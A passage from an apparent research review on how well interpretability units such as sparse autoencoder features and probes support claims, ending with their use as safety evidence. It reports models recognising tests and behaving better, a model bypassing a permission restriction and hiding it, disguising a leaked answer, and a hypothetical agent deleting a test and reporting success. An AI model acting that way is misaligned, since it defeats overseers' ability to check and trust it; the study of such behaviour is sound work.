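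A score for a single unit can also depend heavily on which examples the researcher draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models several times, with different random examples each time. One score was the correlation between a feature's real activations and those that a language model predicted from the feature's label. Lasting differences between features explained essentially none of the variation in this score. The ten best features in one draw were about as likely to be among the ten best in another as ten picked at random. The average over all features was fairly stable, so it may be good enough for describing a whole autoencoder, but somebody choosing one feature as a monitor should first score it on several independent samples.

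Average scores can mislead because they usually count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang found that, out of thousands of features, the ten most frequently active supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contribute most also tend to be the hardest to interpret, so an autoencoder can have a good average score while its most influential features have poor labels.

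### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

All these scores measure how much the inputs that contain the concept overlap with the inputs that activate the unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to distinguish three ways a unit can relate to a concept.

- It detects the concept if it is active on every input that contains it.
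- It separates the concept if it is also inactive on every other input in the data.
- It approximates the concept if the two sets also match beyond the data, apart from an error below some chosen limit.

A unit detects a concept if its response rate is 100%, and separates it if its purity is also 100%. A unit that is always active therefore detects every concept. The framework measures imperfect separation by adding the probabilities of misses and false alarms. The approximation error is the same sum over a wider space of possible inputs, and someone has to choose how much weight each region of that space gets. If those weights don't match how often the actual data falls in each region, a unit can have a small approximation error and still separate the concept poorly on that data.

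A concept-input test can establish detection for the kinds of input the researcher tried. If it includes 100 inputs without the concept, it can also show that the unit separates the concept from those 100, but showing that the unit separates it from everything else in ordinary data requires a large natural sample. Neither method establishes approximation, which matters for a safety monitor because users will send it inputs that resemble nothing in the sample.

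Zhang and colleagues studied features for first letters in 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature's tokens closely matched the letter's in only 5% of cases. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to something like a B near the start. A rule describing when that feature is active scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55, so the usual precaution of testing on new examples would have missed most of the problem.

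A network may represent a concept even if every single unit scores poorly on it. In the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary puts all of the concept's inputs on one side and all other inputs on the other. If other concepts surround it, no single boundary will work, but several together might. With artificial data of this kind, F1 rose from 0.41 for one feature to 0.89 when seven features all had to be active. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.45 to 0.77 with five features, each of which would look like a poor tench detector if tested alone.

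### Equal scores, opposite failures

Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages contain a dangerous request. A narrow unit is active on 50 of those 100 messages and on no others. A broad unit is active on all 100 and on 100 harmless messages.

| | Narrow unit | Broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 50% | 100% |
| Purity | 100% | 50% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
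| Misses | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 |

The two units get the same value on all three combined scores, but almost anyone using them would find one better than the other. If a person reviews each alarm at a cost of $5 and each missed request does $1,000 of damage, the narrow unit's errors cost $50,000 and the broad unit's cost $500. If each alarm instead closes the customer's account automatically, a false alarm costs $1,000, and a miss does only $5 of damage, the narrow unit's errors cost $250 and the broad unit's cost $100,000.

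*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends comparing systems by expected cost in this way. It argues that this is better than correlation, which can favour a system just for making one decision much more often than the other. This is difficult because nobody knows the cost of a missed request for help with a weapon to within a factor of ten. But using F1 also means making an assumption about costs, since it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

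A less demanding option is to weight the two sides of F1 unequally. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) gives the general formula:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. With β = 2 and the response rate as recall, the narrow unit scores 0.56 and the broad one 0.83. If recall means purity, as it does for Oikarinen and colleagues, the narrow unit scores 0.83 and the broad one 0.56.

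Reporting the parts separately avoids the problem and takes no extra work, because the researcher has to calculate them for the combined score anyway. *FADE* (2025), a method for evaluating feature descriptions, reports four numbers. They include clarity, which is whether text written from the description activates the feature strongly, and its own version of purity. In one of its examples, the description captures the feature's main concept, but low purity shows that the feature also responds to other things. In another, the description is too broad. A combined score might be mediocre for both, although the first needs a longer description and the second a narrower one.

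Even separate scores for each direction describe only one unit at a time. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the same description can fit many features, including ones that each respond to a single concept. One feature can therefore score high for "Arabic script" while another fits the label just as well, and somebody who monitors or removes only the first may miss much of the network's information about Arabic.

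## Intervening on the unit

Even a perfect score for a label doesn't show how the network uses the unit. A unit could track a concept closely without influencing the output, just as a brain area could track the ripeness of an apple without affecting the decision to eat it. To test for influence, researchers change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output. They can run the same input twice and change only the unit, so the experiment is better controlled than those biologists can usually run.

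### Removing, forcing and swapping

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. If the model then stops doing something, the unit was contributing to it. The simplest replacement is zero. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers zero unprincipled for most units but acceptable for sparse autoencoder features, which are normally zero. For other units, researchers often use the unit's average activation or its activation on an unrelated input. But the average can also be a value that never occurs in practice. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average can be the centre of that circle.

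Steering forces the activation to a chosen value, or adds some amount of the unit's direction to the network's activations:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. A change in the output shows that the network can respond to the unit, but not that it does so on ordinary inputs, where the unit may never reach the value set by the intervention.

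Researchers can also swap activations between inputs, which they call activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher records the activation of some part of the network on this sentence, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded activation in place of the usual one. If the model now answers "Paris", that part helps to determine the location. This is a stricter test than ablation, because the output has to change to one particular answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that swapping also limits researchers to values that the network reaches on real inputs.

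### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence with a ladder that Judea Pearl devised. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests:

| Rung | Question | A positive answer supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
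| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works against new tricks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that tricked the model into complying, which change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

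A concept-input test intervenes only on the input. It shows only an association between the unit and the output, because the researcher has not changed the unit separately from everything else the input affects.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, whereas Mueller says that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a network because researchers control the whole computation. Each seems right about a different kind of claim. A researcher can remove a unit's activation and rerun the same prompt to test whether the removal would have prevented a particular lie. It is much harder to test whether the model would have told the truth if it hadn't represented deception, because nobody knows which change to the activations would remove that representation.

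Steering belongs on the middle rung. According to Joshi and colleagues, a direction that reliably makes a model more honest or more polite can be used to control that behaviour. A researcher would need further evidence to call it the model's variable for honesty, for example that it works on different kinds of input, affects only honesty, and combines predictably with other interventions. Without this evidence, the direction may mix several concepts, or other directions may work equally well.

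### Forcing the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues steered features by setting them to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for that feature:

| Feature | Setting | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times the maximum | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times the maximum | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
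| Code error, on correct code | 3 times the maximum | Made up an error message |
| Code error, on faulty code | −5 times the maximum | Gave the result the code would have produced without the bug |
| Addition, on code that multiplies 1 by 2 | 5 times the maximum | Answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum |

These results are better evidence for the labels than more activating texts would be. The researchers chose each label by looking at inputs on which the feature was active, then forced the feature on where it was inactive, and the output still fitted the label. The addition result is the most convincing to me because the wrong answer is exactly what adding would give. The feature was also among the ten that contributed most when the model computed the result of code that does add.

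But each of these is one example at one strength. In another example, the model rewrote faulty code without the bug, but Templeton and colleagues warn that this result depended on details of the prompt. Measuring specificity on the output side requires steering on many prompts, at several strengths, and recording what else changes.

### What else changes

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found a direction for each behaviour, such as conciseness or taking initiative, by comparing the model's activations on prompts that express the behaviour with its activations on prompts that suppress it. They steered along each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

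Depending on the model, 15 to 20 of the 67 directions did not reliably change the behaviour they came from. The others changed, on average, about 22 to 33 of the 66 other behaviours, though the number varied widely between directions. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007.

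Many of these side effects may be part of the intended effect, since a model that explains in more depth is bound to be less concise. A single pattern, the contrast between long, elaborate answers and terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. However, overlap between the behaviours doesn't fully explain the side effects. In responses without steering, the main pattern accounted for only 9–10% of the variation, and about half of the side effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern.

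Side effects can also depend on which of two traits is steered. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs. Researchers sometimes check whether a steering direction is safe by measuring its similarity to a safety-related direction. This measure is the same in both orders, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction also didn't indicate that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

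These directions came from contrasting prompts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead tested sparse autoencoder features, using known concepts such as sentiment and tense. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, yet steering a feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. So a unit that responds to only one concept can still influence others.

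Measurements in applied settings also vary a lot:

- In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a study of a model that writes X-ray reports, steering a feature generally produced more changes unrelated to the feature than related ones. Part of this may come from the comparison. If the original report was "No significant interval change" and the steered one was more descriptive, all the added detail counted as unrelated.
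- *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features by how well their activations correlate with good answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 19–25% of the answers that changed under steering got worse. On XSTest, a test of when models refuse, the figure was 35–51%, depending on the version of the method.
- Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, and measured how consistent the effect was across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics collected before steering partly predicted both, but the most useful statistic differed between models.

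A safety team could therefore screen out some of the messier features in advance, but it would still have to test the rest in its own model.

### Degrees or a switch

Ong and colleagues also provide evidence about range of influence, which on the output side means how many distinct behaviours the unit produces at different strengths. For each direction, they found the range of strengths over which the text didn't degenerate. Within that range, the average score rose or fell almost linearly with strength, which suggests that strength controls the degree of a behaviour.

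However, the average score can rise gradually even when the responses to each prompt change abruptly. Suppose that every response scores either 1 or 4 for politeness, and that each of the 96 prompts switches from one score to the other at a different intervention strength. If these thresholds are evenly spread, the average will rise in a straight line although no response is ever moderately polite. A researcher who claims that a unit controls how angry a response is should therefore check that individual prompts produce mildly angry, moderately angry and then furious responses as the strength increases.

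### Permissive and instructive causes

Steering can produce pages of text about a bridge by changing one number, but the unit need not contain everything in the text. Similarly, in a developing embryo, a signal from one tissue can make another tissue form a complicated structure, such as the entire nervous system. The signal turned out to be simple, though many biologists had expected it to be complicated. It switches on processes that the responding cells have already prepared. Biologists call this kind of cause permissive. An instructive cause, by contrast, determines what the result will be like.

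Woodward suggested that instructive causes are simply more specific than permissive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that comparing their specificity isn't enough to distinguish them. On Calcott's account, the permissive cause is a reliable switch between a few complex outcomes, and the instructive cause, typically DNA, has fine-grained control over what the switch does.

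Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott measured only range of influence and overlooked one-to-one specificity. Bourrat holds that permissive and instructive causes can be compared directly after all using both measures, because a permissive cause has less of each property. The example is a radio with a power switch and a dial for eight stations. If all the settings are equally likely, the dial carries 1.5 bits about what you hear and the switch carries 1 bit, so the dial has the greater range of influence. But the switch has the greater one-to-one specificity. Its normalised variation of information, where lower is better, is 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the dial, because the dial makes no difference while the radio is off. The dial is more specific than the switch only if it has ten or more stations.

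In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott replies that the two measures should stay separate because they can disagree. DNA has an enormous range of influence but is not one-to-one, since different sequences can produce the same protein. Calcott also rejects Bourrat's suggestion that permissive causes are background conditions, like the oxygen around a match, because the signal in the embryo is permissive even though it triggers development. In a rejoinder, *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* (2019), Bourrat maintains that Calcott's measure of how precisely a switch works is not a real alternative to one-to-one specificity. Calcott's account seems more useful for interpreting steering because it focuses on where the complexity of the result comes from.

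To write as though it were the Golden Gate Bridge, a model needs facts about the bridge and the ability to write in the first person. A single activation can't hold these, so they must come from elsewhere in the network. The bridge feature is therefore a permissive cause of the text's content. On Calcott's account, the weights of the later layers would be the instructive cause, because retraining them could make the same activation lead to quite different text.

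The answer changes if we treat the researcher's choice of which feature to force as the cause. Forcing the bridge feature leads to text about the bridge, and forcing the addition feature leads to addition. This choice has millions of possible values, so it works like a dial for the subject of the output, even if each feature by itself is only a switch.

Detailed output that fits a concept is weak evidence that the unit represents the whole concept. The unit might represent something narrower, such as one landmark's name, with later layers filling in the rest. Forcing the bridge feature to many different strengths would help test this. If the output mentioned the bridge occasionally at twice the feature's maximum activation, was almost entirely about the bridge at five times, and described the model as the bridge at ten times, the strength would control more than whether the topic comes up.

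### Why steering cannot repair low purity

Suppose a researcher forces two units on, one at a time, while a model answers factual questions, and each makes the model lie. The researcher then counts what activates each unit in 100,000 ordinary messages.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers without steering | 2% | 2% |
| Deceptive answers when forced on | 90% | 90% |
| Activations in ordinary messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
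| Of these, on deception | 900 | 50 |
| Of these, on fiction | 50 | 900 |
| Purity for deception | 90% | 5% |

The steering results are identical, but a monitor built on unit B would raise 19 false alarms for every real one. Unit B might represent something like "the next sentence needn't be true". That signal would be harmless when the model reads or writes a novel, because other units represent that the text is a novel. Those units would be inactive when the researcher forces unit B on during a factual question, so the same signal would make the model lie.

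Purity depends on what activates the unit in ordinary use, whereas a steering result is the probability of a behaviour when a researcher forces the unit on, so neither determines the other. Steering can't reveal what usually activates the unit, because the researcher, rather than the input, sets its activation. But it can show that the unit affects the behaviour, which even a perfectly pure sample of activations can't show.

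Published results confirm that a unit's effects often don't match what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores each feature using the tokens that its direction promotes most strongly when read directly as output. The input score measures how well these tokens match what activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what steering does to the model's text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to choose which ones to steer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s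 "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some of the GPT-2 XL neurons Huang and colleagues studied had activations that correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on tasks that use it.

### Backup causes

A model may use a unit even if removing that unit changes nothing. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

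Here is how this could happen in a network. Suppose the log-odds that a model deceives a user are −4 when two units are inactive, and each active unit adds 8. The probability of deception is then:

- 1.8% with neither unit active
- 98.2% with one active
- more than 99.99% with both active

Ablating either unit alone lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, which a researcher might well dismiss as noise, but ablating both nearly eliminates the deception.

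In a related case, which philosophers call preemption, the backup does nothing until the main cause fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Researchers have found this in language models, where some components take over when others are ablated. Ablating the main component may then have little effect, and researchers can't detect the backup until they have ablated the main one.

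A unit can also matter without affecting the output. Mueller borrows the story of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a small language model, Mueller studied a feature that helps to continue numbered lists. Earlier work had looked only for units that affect the model's prediction, so it was unclear where this feature came from. Mueller looked instead for units that affect the feature itself and found a sequence of features, first for particular numbers, then for series of numbers, then for increasing series.

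Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, by ablating units where they are active and forcing them on where they are inactive. In the example with log-odds, forcing one unit on when both are inactive would raise the probability of deception from 1.8% to 98.2% and reveal the unit's role. Removing combinations of units would also work, but an autoencoder with a million features has about 500 billion pairs to test.

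It isn't clear how often ablation misses a unit's role because other units can fill it. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where several components were each sufficient for the same effect at the same time. Effects usually add up, so removing one unit makes at least some difference. But if networks store certain kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically overlook those kinds.

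### Pathways that are normally unused

Forcing a unit on has the opposite weakness, since it can make an idle part of the network look important. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third unit alone carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it is always zero, but forcing it on would change the output.

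Suppose we swap the activation along a direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The swap pushed information from the disconnected unit into the dormant one, which makes the direction appear to carry the input through the network. No real input produces (3, 2, 1), so swapping along a direction can create combinations that the network never reaches, even though the value along the direction came from a real input.

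Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model answers "Mary" when given a sentence about Mary and John going shopping that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier work had shown that it does this partly by passing on the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find one direction for this information in a layer of neurons that the earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. They then swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite order, which should make the model answer "John".

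| What they swapped | Reduction in the preference for "Mary" | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Swapping the direction in the layer of neurons reduced the preference considerably, but swapping the whole layer did not reduce it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later computations also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same check. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer cannot affect later computations, so Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be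 common.

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of the optimisation method, deny that this is an illusion and think it reflects how networks spread information over many units. They also object to the evidence. They consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. The other measure can mislead, since a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with this much effect could flip it together.

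Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the network that copies its input, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction and find that the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their definition of a swap, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in such a small network affects the output. So the example can't show whether the check is reliable, though it does show that passing it isn't always enough.

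The two groups agree about GPT-2 more than their language suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, also got about 4% for the layer of neurons and about 70% for the residual stream, and concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Neither group thinks the model uses the direction in that layer to represent those positions. They disagree about whether the method misled anyone, which depends on whether a researcher would have taken a 46.7% reduction as a success.

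A comparable precaution when steering a feature is to keep its activation within the range it reaches on ordinary inputs. At ten times the maximum, the model's response may depend on pathways it otherwise never uses. Removing the bridge feature while the model answers a question about the bridge would test more directly whether the model ordinarily uses the feature, provided that the researcher also looks for backup components that could compensate for its removal.

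## Units as safety evidence

Misnaming the Golden Gate Bridge feature would do little harm, but misnaming a deception unit could do a lot, because a developer might retrain a model, delay its release or declare it safe based on what the unit does.

### Deception probes and their labels

To train a probe for deception, researchers need reliably labeled examples of a model being deceptive and of it being honest, and they need more examples with equally reliable labels to test whether the probe works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough of these examples yet. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give somebody a false belief to achieve a goal. A model that repeats a common misconception isn't doing this, and a model that writes dialogue for a liar probably isn't either.

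In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied probes for strategic deception. In one test, a language model plays a trading bot that receives a tip company policy forbids it to use. If the bot trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. Smith and colleagues object that the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play, so the model may be lying in character without trying to deceive the real user. A probe that caught every such lie could therefore be detecting either deception or role-play.

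Other test settings have similar problems:

| Setting | What counts as deception | What else a probe could respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Trading bot | Denying that it had a tip | Playing a character |
| Secret service agent questioned by the President | Contradicting a fact given in the prompt | Writing fiction |
| Question from a user who says they are making a bioweapon | Choosing a wrong answer | A dangerous topic, or an awkward instruction to reply with one letter |
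| Gemini told that it is Qwen, another company's model | Giving its name as Qwen | Nothing deceptive, if the prompt has changed its belief |
| Model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice | A wrong answer to Alice | The name that triggers it |

The last row concerns how strategic the behaviour is, using a scale that Smith and colleagues borrow from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Only the fourth example, a poker player's bluff, is strategic, because the player bluffs to change what an opponent will conclude. We can test whether behaviour is strategic by changing what the target believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner has probably learned a habit, and researchers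 can test a language model in much the same way by varying the prompt.

The agent in the second row comes from MASK, a benchmark that measures how honest models are. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the President with a short scene that described its own posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, but Gemini had written the description of its posture and voice before anyone asked.

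After most MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again. It was much harder to make Gemini drop the Qwen identity after a prompt told it that it was Qwen. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling the model plainly that it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself. If so, the model is sincerely mistaken when it answers "Qwen", and a good deception probe should stay inactive.

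Wrong labels can make a good probe look worse than a bad one. Suppose that 100 test answers are labeled "deceptive" but 30 of them are sincere. A perfect deception probe would flag only the other 70, while a probe that responds whenever a prompt assigns the model a character could flag all 100.

A probe's false alarm rate is also hard to interpret if the probe responds to things other than deception, such as fiction. Researchers often choose a threshold at which a probe flags a fixed share of honest answers, say 1%, and report how many deceptive answers it catches. The 1% applies only to the kind of honest answer they used. If fiction makes up 5% of a service's traffic, and the probe flags 30% of the fiction and 1% of everything else, the overall false alarm rate is about 2.5%, and fiction causes about 61% of the false alarms.

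One remedy is to vary fiction and deception separately. Researchers can easily write a scene in which a character tells the truth, and a probe that is active on it is probably responding to the fiction. The opposite case, strategic deception by a model that isn't playing a character, matters most for safety, but researchers lack reliable examples of it.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Researchers could look for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, rather than deceptive intent. Lies are easier to produce, and strategic deception usually involves the ability to lie. However, researchers still have to find out what the model believes, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction counts as false. A unit that separates true statements from false ones would be useful in a lie detector but wouldn't be enough on its own, because it might also respond to false statements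 written by someone else.

Researchers can instead label an answer deceptive when the model's written reasoning announces an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think these labels are sound for the models they discuss, which mostly had to write out complicated plans. But every example labeled deceptive will then contain words about deception, so a probe for those words could get a perfect score. Researchers would also label a deceptive answer honest if the model didn't write down its intention, although catching such deception is a major reason to look inside the model.

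A third approach is to train a model to hold a particular belief and then to lie about it. The training doesn't always instil the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers normally check by asking the model, but this stops working once they have trained it to hide the answer. Beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says are easier to check. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on models of different sizes and on specially trained models whose beliefs have been verified, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of earlier tests.

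An agent's actions can contradict its words, which provides another way to establish what it believes. A coding agent that deletes a test and then reports that all the tests passed is easier to judge than a chatbot that gives two inconsistent answers. But real tasks also allow more innocent explanations, such as a misunderstanding or a habit left over from training.

A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could tell without good examples of strategic deception to test it on. They also argue that a developer would need evidence that the probe works before doing something costly because of its results, such as halting a deployment.

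Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee that there is a single unit to find. The easiest case would be a feature that has to be active whenever the model deceives anyone. At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored answers, some of which might be deceptive, with nothing inside the table to distinguish them. More realistically, a chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal signal for that tactic, because it finds each move through a separate search. Smith and colleagues expect at least the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. If that is right, the label "deception" will be too broad for nearly any single probe, even one that does well in one setting.

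### Features for noticing a test

Safety testers often stage a situation that tempts a model to misbehave. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model has recognised that it is being tested, so developers look inside the model for evidence of that recognition.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes changes in the model's internal representations during training and experiments that inhibited the ones connected with noticing tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training. They were also active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

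Neither label mentions tests. A feature for suspicious content should also be active on phishing emails and forged invoices, and a model could find a message suspicious without concluding that a researcher wrote it. Real emails that look suspicious would be good hard negatives. If the feature is equally active on them, its activity on the blackmail emails shows some kind of suspicion, but not necessarily awareness of being tested.

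Anthropic also suppressed these features by steering. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This is much better evidence than the activations alone, and it is a reason to worry that the model's behaviour in ordinary tests looks better than it would if the model took them for real situations. But there are several possible explanations:

- The model stopped recognising the test, and recognition had been improving its behaviour.
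- The model became less suspicious in general, including of real emails.
- Suppressing "rationalism and AI safety" weakened something that helps the model behave well whether or not anyone is testing it.
- Suppressing any group of features this strongly would have made the model behave worse.

Suppressing random features by the same amount would test the last explanation. To separate the others, researchers could suppress the original features in situations that the model doesn't take for tests. If it misbehaves more there too, the loss of test awareness can't fully explain the increase. Even if the model mentions tests less often, it may still recognise them.

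*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic tool, which doesn't depend on short labels. The method trains one copy of a language model to turn a list of activations into a written explanation, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from that explanation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. It doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being true or readable, although they became more informative as training went on.

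During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these explanations indicated that the model believed it was being tested in cases where it had not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the finding with independent methods, which matters because a written explanation can be wrong in the same ways as a label. Marking whether each explanation mentions being tested gives a yes-or-no signal with its own response rate and purity, even though an explanation isn't a unit.

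In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. These findings are compatible because a model can represent information that it hardly uses. Part of the distinction could also reflect prompt style, since test prompts may be tidier than real ones. Comparing test prompts with equally tidy real requests would help rule that out.

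### Features for concealment

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes two episodes in which the model covered up something it had done, and the evidence included features from a sparse autoencoder. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of public notes on the card, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attributions to identify causally important features. These attributions estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output, without removing the feature. The feature labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

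In one episode, the model worked around a restriction on its permissions and then hid that it had done so. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the notes, reports that features for backdoors, malware and strategic manipulation were active, and that a written explanation of the activations described "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem through an overly broad database query. It submitted that answer but widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look implausibly precise. Features for rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

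The second episode would be fairly convincing even without the features, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for disguising how precise the answer was. The features add more to the first episode, where the model may have been hiding something or just tidying up. But a feature for malware might also respond to legitimate scripts that change permissions and delete temporary files, so the relevant comparison is with its activation on those scripts.

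Suppose the manipulation feature is active in 90% of real cover-ups and 60% of innocent clean-up scripts. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should be only 60% confident of a cover-up after finding the feature active. If it were active in only 1% of innocent scripts, they could be 99% confident.

Someone who already suspects a cover-up may also pick out the feature labels that support that suspicion, since hundreds of features may be active on a single token and many more over a long episode. Gradient attribution helps by shortening the list. It would help more to choose the features before looking at the episode, and to have someone pick the most relevant labels for a mix of innocent and guilty episodes without knowing which are which.

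Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals. It did not observe either behaviour in the final version of the model. Readers could easily take the label "strategic manipulation" to mean something worse, since it could apply both to a model that cheats on a task and to one that works against its developer.

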